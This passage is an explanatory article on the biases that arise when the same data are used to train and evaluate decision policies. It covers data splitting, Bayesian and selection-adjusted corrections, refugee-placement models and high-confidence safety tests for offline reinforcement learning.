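The excess also varied between random divisions. With a discount factor of 0.98, its standard deviation was 1.42%, nearly as large as its average. If the differences were roughly normal, about one division in eight would have shown no excess. An analyst who splits the data once and sees no drop in the estimate therefore cannot conclude that the original estimate was unbiased.

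### How to split the data

The robot company could apply the same method to its logs:

1. Before fitting anything, put the trips from odd-numbered weeks in part A and those from even-numbered weeks in part B.
2. Fit a model to part A and train a policy, π_A, in it.
3. Fit a new model to part B from scratch.
4. Run π_A in the model fitted to part B and record the cost.
5. Swap the parts: train a policy, π_B, in the model fitted to part B and run it in the model fitted to part A.
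6. Average the two costs.

Statisticians call the version with the swap cross-fitting. In cross-validation with K parts, or folds, the engineers train on all but one part, evaluate on the remaining part, and repeat until they have left out each part once.

The method removes selection bias because training could not favour policies that look good in part B by luck. The estimate can still have the fixed-policy bias, and halving the data roughly doubles that bias.

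The engineers also have to decide whether to keep each customer's history together when they split the data. Mannor and colleagues did not, and divided the observations at random so that their data met the model's Markov assumption, that the next state depends only on the current state and action. But with 95 observations per customer, a random 1% of the observations includes at least one from about 60% of the customers. If some customers are loyal in a way that the 64 states don't capture, their purchases can raise the estimates in both samples.

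A real company should therefore put all of each customer's data in one part. The robot company should at least keep whole trips together, but dividing by week makes the parts more independent, because trips made on the same day share weather and roadworks.

Splitting the data removes only errors that are independent between the parts. Mannor and colleagues warn that it fails when both models share a wrong assumption about the form of the data, as can happen in the refugee placement case below.

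### Which policy the average describes

Cross-fitting produces two policies, π_A and π_B, each trained on half the trips, and a single estimate of their average cost. The company would probably rather deploy a third policy trained on all 50,000 trips, but cross-fitting does not evaluate that policy in either model.

With little data, the difference can reverse the conclusion. In Gupta and colleagues' example with 100 items, a planner with three measurements of each item makes a selection truly worth 2.97 on average. Cross-validation, leaving out one measurement at a time, estimates its value at −1.86, so selecting nothing would look better. That estimate is close to the true average value of a selection based on two measurements of each item, which is −1.87.

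If the goal is only to maximize profit, more data usually gives a better policy, so cross-validation tends to underestimate the policy's profit. This reasoning does not apply to a cost limit, because with more data, training may find a faster policy that is no safer than π_A or π_B.

The company could instead deploy π_A and report only its cost in the model fitted to part B. It could also deploy both policies, picking one at random at the start of each trip. The expected cost of that mixture is exactly the average of the two policies' costs, so the cross-fitted number would describe what the robots do.

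It should not report the lower of the two estimates, which would again be a selected figure.

### What splitting costs

The robot company's logs contain about two near-collisions in which a robot had left the kerb. If each is equally likely to fall in either part, both end up in the same part half the time. The model for the other part is then fitted to data with no examples of danger in the road.

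If both are in part A, the policy trained there will probably avoid the road. The policy trained in part B may use the road freely, and the model fitted to part A will then put the risk at about twice the rate recorded in the full logs. Over many random divisions the errors in the recorded rate cancel, but the company has only one result to act on.

Putting more of the data into training tends to improve the policy, but it leaves less for the check and so makes the estimate less precise. Mannor and colleagues suggest that engineers can often settle this trade-off empirically. But if the company tries several splits and reports the one with the lowest cost, it reintroduces selection bias.

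Gupta and colleagues studied how many cross-validation folds to use in a simulation of drones that deliver defibrillators in Ontario. The planner chose among 31 possible depots and decided which cardiac arrests to send a drone to. Using two folds gave biased results however many cardiac arrests the simulation included, because each policy was trained on half the data. With 100 samples, they tried between 2 and 100 folds and found no obvious rule for choosing the best number.

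### Corrections that train on every record

Researchers have developed several ways to correct the estimate without setting data aside. *Unbiased Estimation of the Value of an Optimized Policy*, by Portugaly and Pfeiffer of Microsoft's Bing Ads (2018), starts from a randomized trial. Suppose the catalogue company tosses a coin for each customer to decide whether to send them a certain catalogue. It then draws many random samples of its customers with replacement and trains a separate predictor on each sample to estimate the catalogue's effect.

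Any given sample omits about 37% of the customers. To decide whether the policy would mail to a particular customer, the company consults only the predictors whose samples omitted that customer. These are called out-of-bag predictions. The estimated gain from the policy is

$$\hat V(\Pi) = \sum_{i\in\Pi}\left[\frac{T_i}{p_i}Y_i - \frac{1-T_i}{1-p_i}Y_i\right]$$

where Π is the set of customers to whom the policy would mail, Y_i is the profit from customer i, T_i is 1 if the trial sent that customer the catalogue and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the probability of sending it. With a fair coin, a customer who got the catalogue and brought in $6 counts as +12, and one who didn't get it and brought in $4 counts as −8.

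The estimate is unbiased because the decision about each customer is independent of that customer's coin toss. This requires the company to have assigned catalogues at random, independently and with known probabilities. A company that simply mails to its likeliest buyers doesn't meet this requirement. The estimate describes the out-of-bag decisions for the customers in the trial, so a policy that combines all the predictors and applies them to new customers may do slightly better or worse.

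The method handles one decision per customer. On a delivery, each action changes the states that follow, so the robot company would have to resample whole trips and use the products of probability ratios described earlier, which have high variance.

Gupta and colleagues correct the in-sample estimate directly. A plan's predicted worth exceeds its true worth by the sum of the measurement errors in the items it includes. Nobody can observe those errors, but their sum equals the rate at which the best predicted worth would rise if the errors grew. Gupta and colleagues estimate this rate by adding artificial noise to one measurement at a time and solving the problem again. In the simplest case, the correction for item j is

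$$D_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[V(Z+\delta_j e_j) - V(Z)\mid Z\right]}{h\sqrt{\nu_j}}$$

Here V(Z) is the best predicted worth given the measurements Z, and e_j is a vector that is 1 for item j and 0 elsewhere. The artificial noise δ_j is normal with a mean of zero, ν_j is the precision of the measurement (one divided by its variance), and the small number h controls the amount of noise. If adding noise raises the predicted optimum a lot, noise already in the measurements was probably responsible for much of that optimum. Subtracting the corrections for all 100 items lowers the average estimate from 18.36 to 2.95, close to the true value of 2.97.

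In the drone simulation, this correction had a lower mean squared error than cross-validation at every number of folds tested. A policy chosen with it saved 1.43% more time overall than one chosen by two-fold cross-validation, and 13.8% more for patients over 600 seconds from a depot. The test somewhat favoured the correction, because the simulated errors were normal with known precision, as the theory assumes.

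The theory also requires the objective to be linear in the uncertain quantities and the plans to change little when one measurement changes. The catalogue company could meet the first condition if it knew the transition probabilities and was unsure only of the profits. If it also has to estimate those probabilities, the objective becomes nonlinear, a case Gupta and colleagues leave open. The method also needs to know in advance which plans are allowed, but the robot company can only estimate which policies meet its cost limit.

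### Combining the estimate with a prior

Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian estimates as the remedy for the optimizer's curse. The analyst specifies a prior distribution for the true values and an error distribution for the estimates, and then ranks the options by their posterior means, the expected true values given the data. If the true costs vary normally around m with variance τ² and the errors have variance σ², the posterior mean for policy i is

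$$\mathbb{E}[C_i \mid \hat C_i] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\left(\hat C_i - m\right)$$

With equal variances, this is the correction that moved the robot company's estimates halfway to 10 and needed no further adjustment for selection.

A prior can also correct the model itself. In the electronic companion to their article, Mannor and colleagues give each row of transition probabilities a Dirichlet prior, which works like a set of imaginary earlier observations. The robot, for example, had ten ways past an obstacle, each tried five times and each with a true near-collision risk of one in five. If the prior counts as five more tries with one near-collision, an action with no near-collisions in its five real tries gets an estimated risk of 1/10 instead of zero.

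That is still half the true risk. A prior worth 45 tries with nine near-collisions would give 9/50, or 0.18, which is closer only because all ten actions are equally risky. If one of them were almost free of risk, the same prior would overstate its risk. Valuing the policy at the average transition probabilities isn't enough either, because the value depends on them nonlinearly. The company has to add a correction like the one for fixed-policy bias or average the value over many models drawn from the posterior.

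*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian results are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection. To address this, it sets the strength of the correction separately for each experiment.

### Intervals that allow for selection

The company may want to know how high the cost could plausibly be. A standard 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of an estimate, but *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that it does not have 95% coverage for a policy chosen because its estimate was the lowest. If ten policies have equal costs and independent normal errors, the interval around the lowest estimate contains the true cost only 78% of the time, and with 100 policies only 8% of the time. When the interval misses the true cost, the true cost is nearly always above it.

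Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey addressed this in 2024 with a method described in *Valuing Winners* (2026). They calculate how the winning estimate would be distributed given that it won. For independent normal errors, a winner with estimate ĉ must have come in below the runner-up's estimate r, so the probability of an estimate as low as ĉ is

$$F(\hat c; C) = \frac{\Phi\left((\hat c - C)/\sigma\right)}{\Phi\left((r - C)/\sigma\right)}$$

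where C is the true cost and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The value of C that makes F equal to 0.5 is a median-unbiased estimate, meaning one that is as likely to be too high as too low. The values that make F equal to 0.975 and 0.025 are the ends of a 95% interval.

Suppose the lowest estimate is 7 near-collisions per thousand trips and σ is 2. If the runner-up is at 11, the corrected estimate is 7.1 and the interval runs from 3.1 to 11.7, not much wider than the standard interval of 3.1 to 10.9. If the runner-up is at 7.5, the corrected estimate rises to 12.1 and the interval runs from 3.9 to 36.6. When two policies are nearly tied, we learn little about the winner's true near-collision rate from the fact that it won.

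To avoid such wide intervals, Andrews and colleagues also devised a hybrid. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes it as using the conditional interval when the signal is strong and otherwise using simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to cover all the candidates at once. For ten independent policies, a simultaneous interval extends 2.8 standard deviations each way, or from 1.4 to 12.6 in this example. The hybrid has the stated coverage over all the datasets the company might have collected, but not necessarily over those in which a particular policy wins. It did extremely well in that paper's comparisons.

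Newer methods relax some of these limits. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add some randomness to the choice of winner and report getting shorter intervals than existing approaches while selecting nearly as well. For policies that make a series of decisions, *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) applies a two-step interval that allows for ties and for strong correlation between the estimates.

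These intervals require a known, finite list of candidates and a good approximation to the joint distribution of their errors. Training searches through far more policies than any such list contains. If the company trained ten policies on all its logs and adjusted only for choosing among those ten, the adjustment would not account for the selection during training.

The firm can combine the methods instead. The engineers train ten policies on part A, score all ten on part B, and choose the one with the lowest estimate. Part B played no role in training, so the interval only has to allow for the choice among ten. Checking whether the chosen policy meets the limit then calls for a test designed for pass-or-fail questions.

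## Refugee placement, where a second model repeats the first one's errors

If a type of model would make the same error on any set of records, splitting the data doesn't remove that error, because a second model of that type will make it too. Bastani and colleagues, who ran the survey of *Management Science*, studied such errors in refugee placement. The aim there is high employment, so an overoptimistic estimate is again one that is too high.

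### One decision per refugee

Resettlement agencies in the United States choose a city for each arriving refugee. For some refugees, family ties determine the city. The rest, called free cases, can go to any city with room for them. The agencies record whether each refugee has a job after 90 days.

In 2018, researchers from Stanford University's Immigration Policy Lab proposed an algorithm for placing free cases. It uses past placements to predict each refugee's chance of employment in every city, then finds the assignment that maximizes predicted employment within the cities' capacities. The researchers used the same predictions to estimate the gain in employment. Narges Ahani and colleagues did the same for a similar tool, Annie MOORE, which they described in 2021. The estimated gains in the two studies ranged from 22% to 75%.

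Suppose an evaluator scores a policy π with a model that had no part in choosing it. Bastani and colleagues write the average estimate as

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J(\pi)] = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_X\left[\sum_t \pi(t\mid X)\,R(X,t)\right]$$

where J(π) is the true employment rate, π(t | X) is the probability that the policy sends a refugee with characteristics X to city t, and R is the predicted chance of employment minus the true one. The bias is the model's average error over the placements that the new policy makes. It can be large even if the average error over past placements is zero.

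Each refugee gets one placement, so errors can't build up over a simulated trip. But the bias has the same form as the robot company's, which is the amount by which the model understates future cost at each step, summed over the trip. A placement is a trip of one step. If a second model can repeat the first one's errors in a placement, it can repeat them at every step of a delivery.

### A setting where placement makes no difference

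To see how large a false gain could be, Bastani and colleagues built a synthetic version of the problem in which the true gain is zero. They drew the refugees' ages, education, countries of origin and other characteristics from the distributions in the 2018 study, and assigned each past refugee at random to one of 43 cities. A refugee with characteristics x in city t finds work with probability

$$f(x,t) = \tfrac{1}{2} f_X(x) + \tfrac{1}{2} f_L(t)$$

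The first term depends only on the refugee and the second only on the city, so a good city improves everyone's chances by the same amount. When every city is full, moving one refugee there means moving another out, and the two changes cancel. All assignments therefore give the same expected employment.

Bastani and colleagues compared three types of model. They trained each model on 33,000 refugees and used it to place 1,000 new ones, repeating the placement and evaluation 250 times. LASSO logistic regression adds up weighted characteristics and converts the sum to a probability, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Honest random forests average many decision trees, using some records to build each tree and others to calculate its predictions. Gradient-boosted trees, which the 2018 study used, add trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

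They first scored each assignment with the model that had produced it. Then, as Ahani and colleagues had done, they scored it with 250 models of the same type, each trained on a bootstrap sample of the original 33,000 refugees.

| Type of model | False gain in the original model | False gain in the bootstrapped models |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO logistic regression | Moderate | At least as large |
| Honest random forests | Moderate | Mostly gone |
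| Gradient-boosted trees | Very large, about 60% | Smaller, but still large |

With a third of refugees in work, an estimated 60% gain would mean 20 more jobs for every 100 refugees, but those jobs would not exist.

The bootstrapped models are not independent of the original one, because they are trained on many of the same refugees and so on much of the same random variation in outcomes. For the boosted trees, whose predictions change a lot from sample to sample, a model trained on entirely separate refugees would probably have reduced the false gain further, but Bastani and colleagues didn't simulate this case.

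They also estimated the gain by importance weighting, which was right on average but too noisy to be useful. Weighting uses only the refugees whose actual city matches the algorithm's choice. If the 43 cities were equally large, that would be about 23 of the 1,000. If a third of those 23 were employed, a 95% interval would extend about 19 percentage points each way, so a 60% gain would be barely distinguishable from none.

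### A false gain without any noise

Bastani and colleagues believe the LASSO results come from misspecification, meaning that no choice of weights can reproduce the true probabilities. A smaller example shows how a misspecified logistic regression can predict a gain where there is none.

Suppose there are two groups of refugees, A and B, and two cities. The stronger city raises everyone's chance of a job by 20 percentage points. An analyst has unlimited data, with equal numbers of refugees in all four combinations of group and city, and fits a logistic regression with one weight for the group and one for the city.

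| | Weaker city | Stronger city |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, true chance | 10% | 30% |
| Group A, predicted | 12% | 28% |
| Group B, true chance | 50% | 70% |
| Group B, predicted | 48% | 72% |

The curve that turns the weighted sum into a probability is steepest at 50%, so the same city weight produces a larger gain for group B, 24 points compared with 16 for group A. If each city has room for one refugee, the optimizer sends the one from group B to the stronger city. The predicted total for the pair is 0.84 jobs, but the true total is 0.80 whichever one goes there.

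The prediction is 5% too high, and a second analyst with new records would get the same result. Adding weights for combinations of group and city would fix the problem in this example. The LASSO model in the simulation had such weights, but its penalty shrank them toward zero.

### A straight line fitted to a peak

Bastani and colleagues rely on proofs instead of simulation for evaluation models trained on separate data. Each proof uses an example simple enough to solve by hand.

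The first has a single treatment t between 0 and 1, such as the size of a dose, and no differences between people. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of y_max at t = t₀, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at t = 1. Past treatments were random, with every value equally likely. The analyst has unlimited data without noise and fits a straight line through zero, which has the slope

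$$\hat\beta = \frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2}$$

With a peak of height 1 at t₀ = 0.99, the line has a slope of 0.995 and explains 96% of the variation in outcomes. Because the line keeps rising, the optimizer picks t = 1, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 and the true one is 0. As the peak moves closer to 1, the line's mean squared error on past data falls toward 0, while its error at the chosen treatment grows toward the full height of the peak.

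If the analyst splits the data in half, both halves give the same line because neither contains noise, so the evaluation model also predicts 0.995. The formula for correlated errors does not cover this case, because it assumes that both models are right on average for every policy.

The robot company could make the same mistake when predicting near-collisions. Suppose near-collisions with pedestrians become steadily rarer the closer a robot drives to the kerb, but in the last few centimetres the robot starts dropping into traffic. A straight line fitted to the logs would predict that the very edge is the safest place to drive, and so would a line fitted to logs from different weeks.

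An analyst who checked the right records would notice the problem. One past treatment in a hundred lies beyond the peak, and those outcomes average 0.5, while the line predicts more than 0.98. Bastani and colleagues accept that such a sudden drop might be unlikely in practice, but argue that real problems have many characteristics and treatments, which leave far more room for such errors. With 43 cities and dozens of possible backgrounds, most combinations have few records to check.

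### One effect divided between two features

A more flexible model could fit the peak, so the second example uses a model that can represent the truth exactly. It still gets the answer wrong because of regularization, which covers techniques that constrain a model's weights or predictions so that it doesn't fit noise.

The example needs only two treatments, which can stand for two cities. Nearly all past refugees went to the larger one. The outcome, say earnings relative to the average, depends only on a characteristic x, such as language skill relative to the average. It rises by b for each unit of x in both cities. The analyst fits

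$$\hat Q(x,t) = \beta_1 t + \beta_2 x + \beta_3\, t x$$

where t is 1 for the larger city and 0 for the smaller. The correct weights are 0, b and 0. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to its fitting error. If the whole effect is on x, the penalty is λb². If it is split evenly between x and tx, the penalty is only half as large, and the predictions for the larger city stay the same. The predictions for the smaller city are then wrong, but so few records come from there that they hardly affect the fit.

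Let q be the smaller city's share of the records. With a large sample and a small λ, the weight on tx comes to about bλ/(2λ + q), which is close to b/2 if λ is much larger than q. The model then predicts that language skill is worth twice as much in the larger city. So the optimizer sends refugees with above-average skill there and everyone else to the smaller city. If x has a standard normal distribution, the predicted gain is

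$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{2\lambda+q}$$

or up to about 0.2b. The true gain is zero.

Fitting the models to separate samples does not help, because few refugees went to the smaller city in any sample. Ridge regression divides the effect the same way each time. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, models fitted to separate samples are all accurate, have nearly the same weights, and all predict the same false gain. This gain can be any size, because b can be any size.

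In the proof, the smaller city's share shrinks in proportion to λ as the sample grows. If the share instead stays constant, more data does solve the problem. With q = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the false gain is about 0.13b. A hundred times as much data would typically allow a λ one tenth as large, which would reduce the false gain to about 0.03b. The proof's constants are also so large that its guarantee applies only to samples of more than ten million records, although the effect can occur in much smaller ones.

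In the robot company's case, the pavement corresponds to the larger city, the road to the smaller one, and speed to language skill. Suppose near-collisions increase with speed at the same rate on both, but 499 of every 500 logged trips stay on the pavement. A ridge regression with a large enough penalty would attribute half of the increase to speed in general and half to speed on the pavement. It would then predict that near-collisions on the road increase with speed at only half the true rate. Training against this model would send fast robots onto the road, and a second model fitted to the other half of the logs would make the same error and give the policy a good score.

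Large neural networks don't divide effects by such a simple formula, but engineers regularize them too, for instance by stopping training early. These networks also have to extend what they learn on the pavement to the road.

### Why the usual tests miss it

The 53 papers in the survey that relied on a model each used the same family of model to choose a policy and to evaluate it, so even in the four that split their data, the second model could have repeated the first one's errors. The most common defence was accuracy, while 19 papers pointed to stability and seven to calibration.

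A model is stable if it changes little when an analyst retrains it on different samples. In both proofs, the models are almost perfectly stable and give the same wrong answer. Bastani and colleagues say the LASSO error persists in the simulation because the model is stable. Ahani and colleagues had found that their gains stayed positive and within a narrow range across bootstrapped models, and took this as evidence of robustness, but a model with a fixed error would have produced the same pattern.

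When a model is calibrated, about half of the refugees it gives a 50% chance of finding work do find it. Calibration is measured on the mix of placements in the test data. Suppose 95% of the past placements with a 50% prediction were common combinations of refugee and city, where the true employment rate was 50%, and the other 5% were rare combinations, where it was 30%. The rate for the whole group is then 49%, close to the prediction. If the optimizer raises the share of rare combinations to half, the rate falls to 40% while the prediction stays at 50%.

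Some of the survey's other findings are harder to excuse than relying on such tests. Eleven papers set aside data to test their predictions but never used them to evaluate the policy. Nine reported confidence intervals for the gain, but none of these intervals accounted for the optimization. No paper used data from a randomized trial, which would have made importance weighting straightforward.

The survey covers a single journal. A keyword search of papers from 2015 to 2024 gave 875 results, from which the language model GPT-5.2 picked 111 by title and abstract. Bastani and colleagues then read these and kept 55. They looked for papers whose abstracts claimed an improvement from the optimized decision, so the survey shows how researchers support such claims but doesn't measure how often companies rely on them.

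### The placement researchers check their gains

Before publishing, Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both groups of placement researchers. The Stanford group responded with new estimates from real placements. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, used importance weighting and a doubly robust method that corrects the model's predictions with recorded outcomes:

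$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mu_i(g_i) + \mathbf{1}(A_i=g_i)\,\frac{Y_i-\mu_i(A_i)}{\pi_i}\right]$$

Here g_i is the city that the algorithm chooses for refugee i, μ_i is the predicted chance of a job there, and A_i is the city where the refugee actually went. Y_i is 1 if the refugee found work and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the probability of the actual placement. The first term is the model's estimate, and the second corrects it when the two cities match. Suppose the model predicted a 50% chance of a job for a refugee in a city that receives one refugee in 50, and the refugee went there and found no work. The correction is −0.5/0.02 = −25, which is averaged over all N refugees.

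On average, the corrections cancel the model's error R over the new placements, whatever caused it. A bad model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided that the placement probabilities are right and the test refugees' data wasn't used in training. An estimate that relies on a second model instead of the corrections can still be biased when both conditions hold.

The group applied both methods to its original 2018 models and to newer ones. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. About 34% of the refugees actually found work.

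| Placements evaluated | Model alone | Importance weighting | Corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data and models | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| The same, small cities pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| 2016 arrivals, new models | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| The same, small cities pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

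Pooling combines the cities that each receive under 1% of refugees into one destination, within which refugees are placed at random. This avoids the largest weights. In other variants, Bansak and colleagues placed refugees in order of arrival or estimated the placement probabilities from the refugees' characteristics.

They conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results, and the estimates fit that conclusion. They report 30 intervals, one for each combination of three correction methods and ten variants, and the model's own estimate lies inside every one. Importance weighting gave a higher gain than the model in six variants and a lower gain in four, whereas a serious winner's curse should have made the importance-weighted estimate lower in most variants.

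But the intervals are wide. Six of the 30 include a gain of zero, and 26 include a gain half as large as the model's. The reply is good evidence that some of the gain was real, but much weaker evidence that the model's figure was accurate. The evidence also depends on the agency's past placements having been effectively random, a claim Bansak and colleagues base on their own checks and on conversations with the agency.

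They suggest that regularization may have protected their estimates. Their boosted trees use several restrictions that pull predictions towards the average. If a model detects which refugees do well in which cities but understates the differences, the optimizer can find a good assignment even though the predicted gain is too small. The newer models are Bayesian, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy, so their estimates need no further correction for selection if the prior is reasonable.

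In the ridge example, regularization has the opposite effect. The penalty shrinks the weights there too, but this makes the model predict a difference between the cities that does not exist. Regularization can therefore make an estimate too low or too high, depending on whether the differences it distorts are real. In the simulation none were real, so every predicted gain was false. Bastani and colleagues stress that their simulation does not show that the actual placement policies are ineffective.

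A randomized trial could settle the question without a model or weights. Switzerland has been running one since 2020 with GeoMatch, the Stanford group's tool. According to Stanford University, about half of the asylum seekers in the trial get a recommendation meant to maximize their chances of employment after three years, and the others follow the usual procedure. The Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*, an undated summary, reports that more than 1,000 families have been placed with the tool's help and that the outcomes are not yet ready to analyse.

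### Whether to give up model-based estimates

Bastani and colleagues advise against evaluating policies with a model's predictions of unseen outcomes, even if the model looks strong, but their own results suggest some exceptions. The bootstrapped forests removed most of the false gain in the simulation. Regularization bias fades as data accumulate, as long as every option keeps its share of the records. And if a company gives everyone the same treatment, as in a simple comparison of two prices, its model can be the average outcome for each option. These averages are unbiased, so splitting the data is enough. Mannor and colleagues' table of averages for 64 customer states is close to this case, apart from any error due to the coarse states.

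These exceptions don't help a company much if it can't tell whether one applies. In other versions of the simulation, Bastani and colleagues found sizeable errors in both directions with the bootstrapped forests, and they warn against treating any of the three types of model as safe. An analyst using ridge regression can at least compare λ with the share of rare records, but a neural network has no single number to use in that comparison.

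They consider the risk greatest with "medium data", meaning enough records to fit a model that passes the usual tests but too few for importance weighting to contradict it. The data on 33,000 refugees are an example. In this situation the model predicts a large gain with little variation, while importance weighting, the unbiased check, gives an interval so wide that it seems consistent with almost any result.

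Bastani and colleagues' advice is sound when the model's estimate is the only evidence for a claim or for meeting a limit. It goes too far if it means leaving models out of the evaluation, though they do allow methods that combine predictions with real outcomes. The corrected estimates for refugees are usually more precise than importance weighting alone because they include a model. Bastani and colleagues' statement that model-based estimates are systematically optimistic is also too general, given the real placements.

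The robot company also has medium data. Its logs are enough to fit an accurate model, but a correction for the road-using policy can use only the few held-back trips where a robot left the kerb.

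## Testing a safety limit on logged data held back from training

A company with a cost limit needs to decide whether a policy meets it. This requires a test that an unsafe policy will rarely pass, run on records that weren't used to choose the policy. An unbiased estimate of the cost isn't enough, because a policy whose true cost is just over the limit gets an estimate under it almost half the time.

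### One candidate and one test

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, set out a general design for such tests. They call algorithms that follow it Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character created by Isaac Asimov, as Thomas explained to UMass Amherst. The user supplies a measure of harm, g, which is above zero when a policy is unacceptable, and a tolerated failure rate, δ. For the robot company, g could be a policy's cost minus the limit. An algorithm a that turns a dataset D into a policy a(D) must then satisfy

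$$\Pr\left(g(a(D)) \le 0\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

The probability is over random draws of the data. If δ is 0.05 and the company could collect its logs repeatedly, running the algorithm each time, it would get an unsafe policy at most one time in 20.

The usual design has four steps:

1. Divide the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a single candidate policy that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
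3. Use the second part to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's g.
4. If the bound is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The second step takes the coming test into account. The size of the second part of the data largely determines the safety margin, so the algorithm can predict the margin and pass over a fast policy whose cost is barely under the limit. One version doubles the predicted margin, which seems sensible because the candidate's estimated cost on the first part is too low. If the second step still underestimates the cost or the margin, more candidates fail the test, but the test remains as strict.

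When the algorithm returns "no solution found", the company keeps its old policy. This will happen often if there is little data or the limit is strict.

The 5% failure rate applies to all runs of the algorithm. If few candidates are safe, the share of unsafe policies among those that pass can be much higher.

Thomas and colleagues distinguish Seldonian algorithms, whose bounds always hold, from quasi-Seldonian ones, which rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as an average being exactly normally distributed. Seldonian algorithms can need much more data. In an artificial example about predicting job applicants' aptitude fairly, the Seldonian version needed about 300,000 records to return a solution more than half the time, compared with about 10,000 for a quasi-Seldonian version based on Student's t-test.

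### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

For a test with a sequence of decisions, Thomas and colleagues simulated a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body doesn't produce enough insulin. Before each meal, the person injects a dose of

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{blood glucose} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}$$

CR and CF are settings that differ from person to person. If CR is too low, the person injects too much insulin, and their blood sugar can fall dangerously low. If CR is too high, their blood sugar stays too high.

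The experiment started with a doctor's guess that CR should be between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. These ranges include good settings as well as some that often cause dangerously low blood sugar. For each day, the simulator drew a random pair of settings from the ranges, generated three meals of random size at random times, and recorded blood sugar every minute. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing.

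The algorithm could replace the doctor's ranges with any of 27 pairs of narrower ranges, each pair covering a quarter of the original area. Its objective penalized both high and low blood sugar. Its safety constraint prohibited new ranges that increased a measure of low blood sugar, with δ set to 0.05.

In this experiment, Thomas and colleagues tested all 27 candidates on all the records instead of splitting the data, which they could do because the candidates were fixed in advance. To allow for the number of tests, they used stricter bounds. They calculated 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the doctor's ranges, and gave each a failure rate of 0.05/28. With plenty of data, this widens the margin from 1.64 standard errors to 2.91. The algorithm then chose the candidate with the best estimated performance among those that passed.

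The comparison algorithm was the same but had no safety test. Thomas and colleagues ran both 200 times with different amounts of data, up to a year's worth. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes changed the settings after only a month of data and always changed them after about five months. It never chose ranges that made low blood sugar more common. With little data, the comparison algorithm often chose such ranges, even though its objective also penalized low blood sugar.

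The test caused little delay, since the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions frequently at roughly the same time as the comparison algorithm's failure rate fell below 5%, which happened at about 75 days. In a variant that constrained high blood sugar instead, all 27 candidates would have either broken the constraint or performed worse overall, and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm returned "no solution found" every time.

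The diabetes simulation drew one random pair of settings per day, so the estimate for each candidate is the average over the days whose settings fell within that candidate's ranges. With 150 days of data, that is about 37 days per candidate, all weighted equally. The robot company faces a harder problem because a robot makes many choices on each trip, and its old policy seldom made the risky ones. In future, the company could copy the diabetes design by drawing a setting at random for each trip, such as how long the robot waits before it leaves the kerb. But some of those trips would carry the risk that the company wants to learn about.

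### A limit enforced on the training data

Instead of running a separate test, one can keep a policy's estimated cost under the limit during training. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this works when the estimate comes from the training data.

The experiment used 10,000 small, randomly generated decision problems with a cost limit of 0.1. In each problem, an old policy whose true cost was either 0.09 or 0.11 produced between 10 and 2,000 trajectories, and new policies were trained on them. Because the problems were artificial, the policies' true costs could be calculated exactly.

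One of the methods they tested is the robot company's, which fits a model by counting and then finds the best policy that meets the limit in the model. With little data, these policies broke the limit severely and earned no more reward than the old policy, even when the old policy was safe. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the policies exploiting states and actions that the data barely cover.

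COptiDICE does without a dynamics model. It estimates a ratio w(s, a), which is how often the new policy would take action a in state s compared with how often the logs contain that combination. OptiDICE, the earlier method that it extends, chooses w to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{logs}}\left[w(s,a)\,r(s,a)\right] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{logs}}\left[f(w(s,a))\right]$$

as *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives in detail. The second term penalizes policies that stray far from the logs, and α sets the size of the penalty. A further condition ensures that some policy could actually produce these ratios.

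The plain version of COptiDICE also requires the average of w(s, a)c(s, a) over the logs to stay under the limit. When the old policy was safe, this version broke the limit less than the counting model did, but staying close to the logs did not ensure safety. When the old policy had a cost of 0.11, every method that used a plain estimate broke the limit severely, because staying close to the logs then meant staying close to an unsafe policy.

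The full version replaces the plain estimate with a conservative upper bound. It looks for the least favourable reweighting of the records:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\left[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,d^D) \le \epsilon$$

Here d^D is the distribution of the records, p̃ is the altered distribution, and the KL divergence measures how much they differ. The reweighted records must also remain consistent with the estimated ratios. Suppose 5% of the records carry a cost of one unit and all the ratios are 1. If we ignore the consistency condition, an ε of 0.01 lets the reweighting raise the estimate from 5% to about 8.4%.

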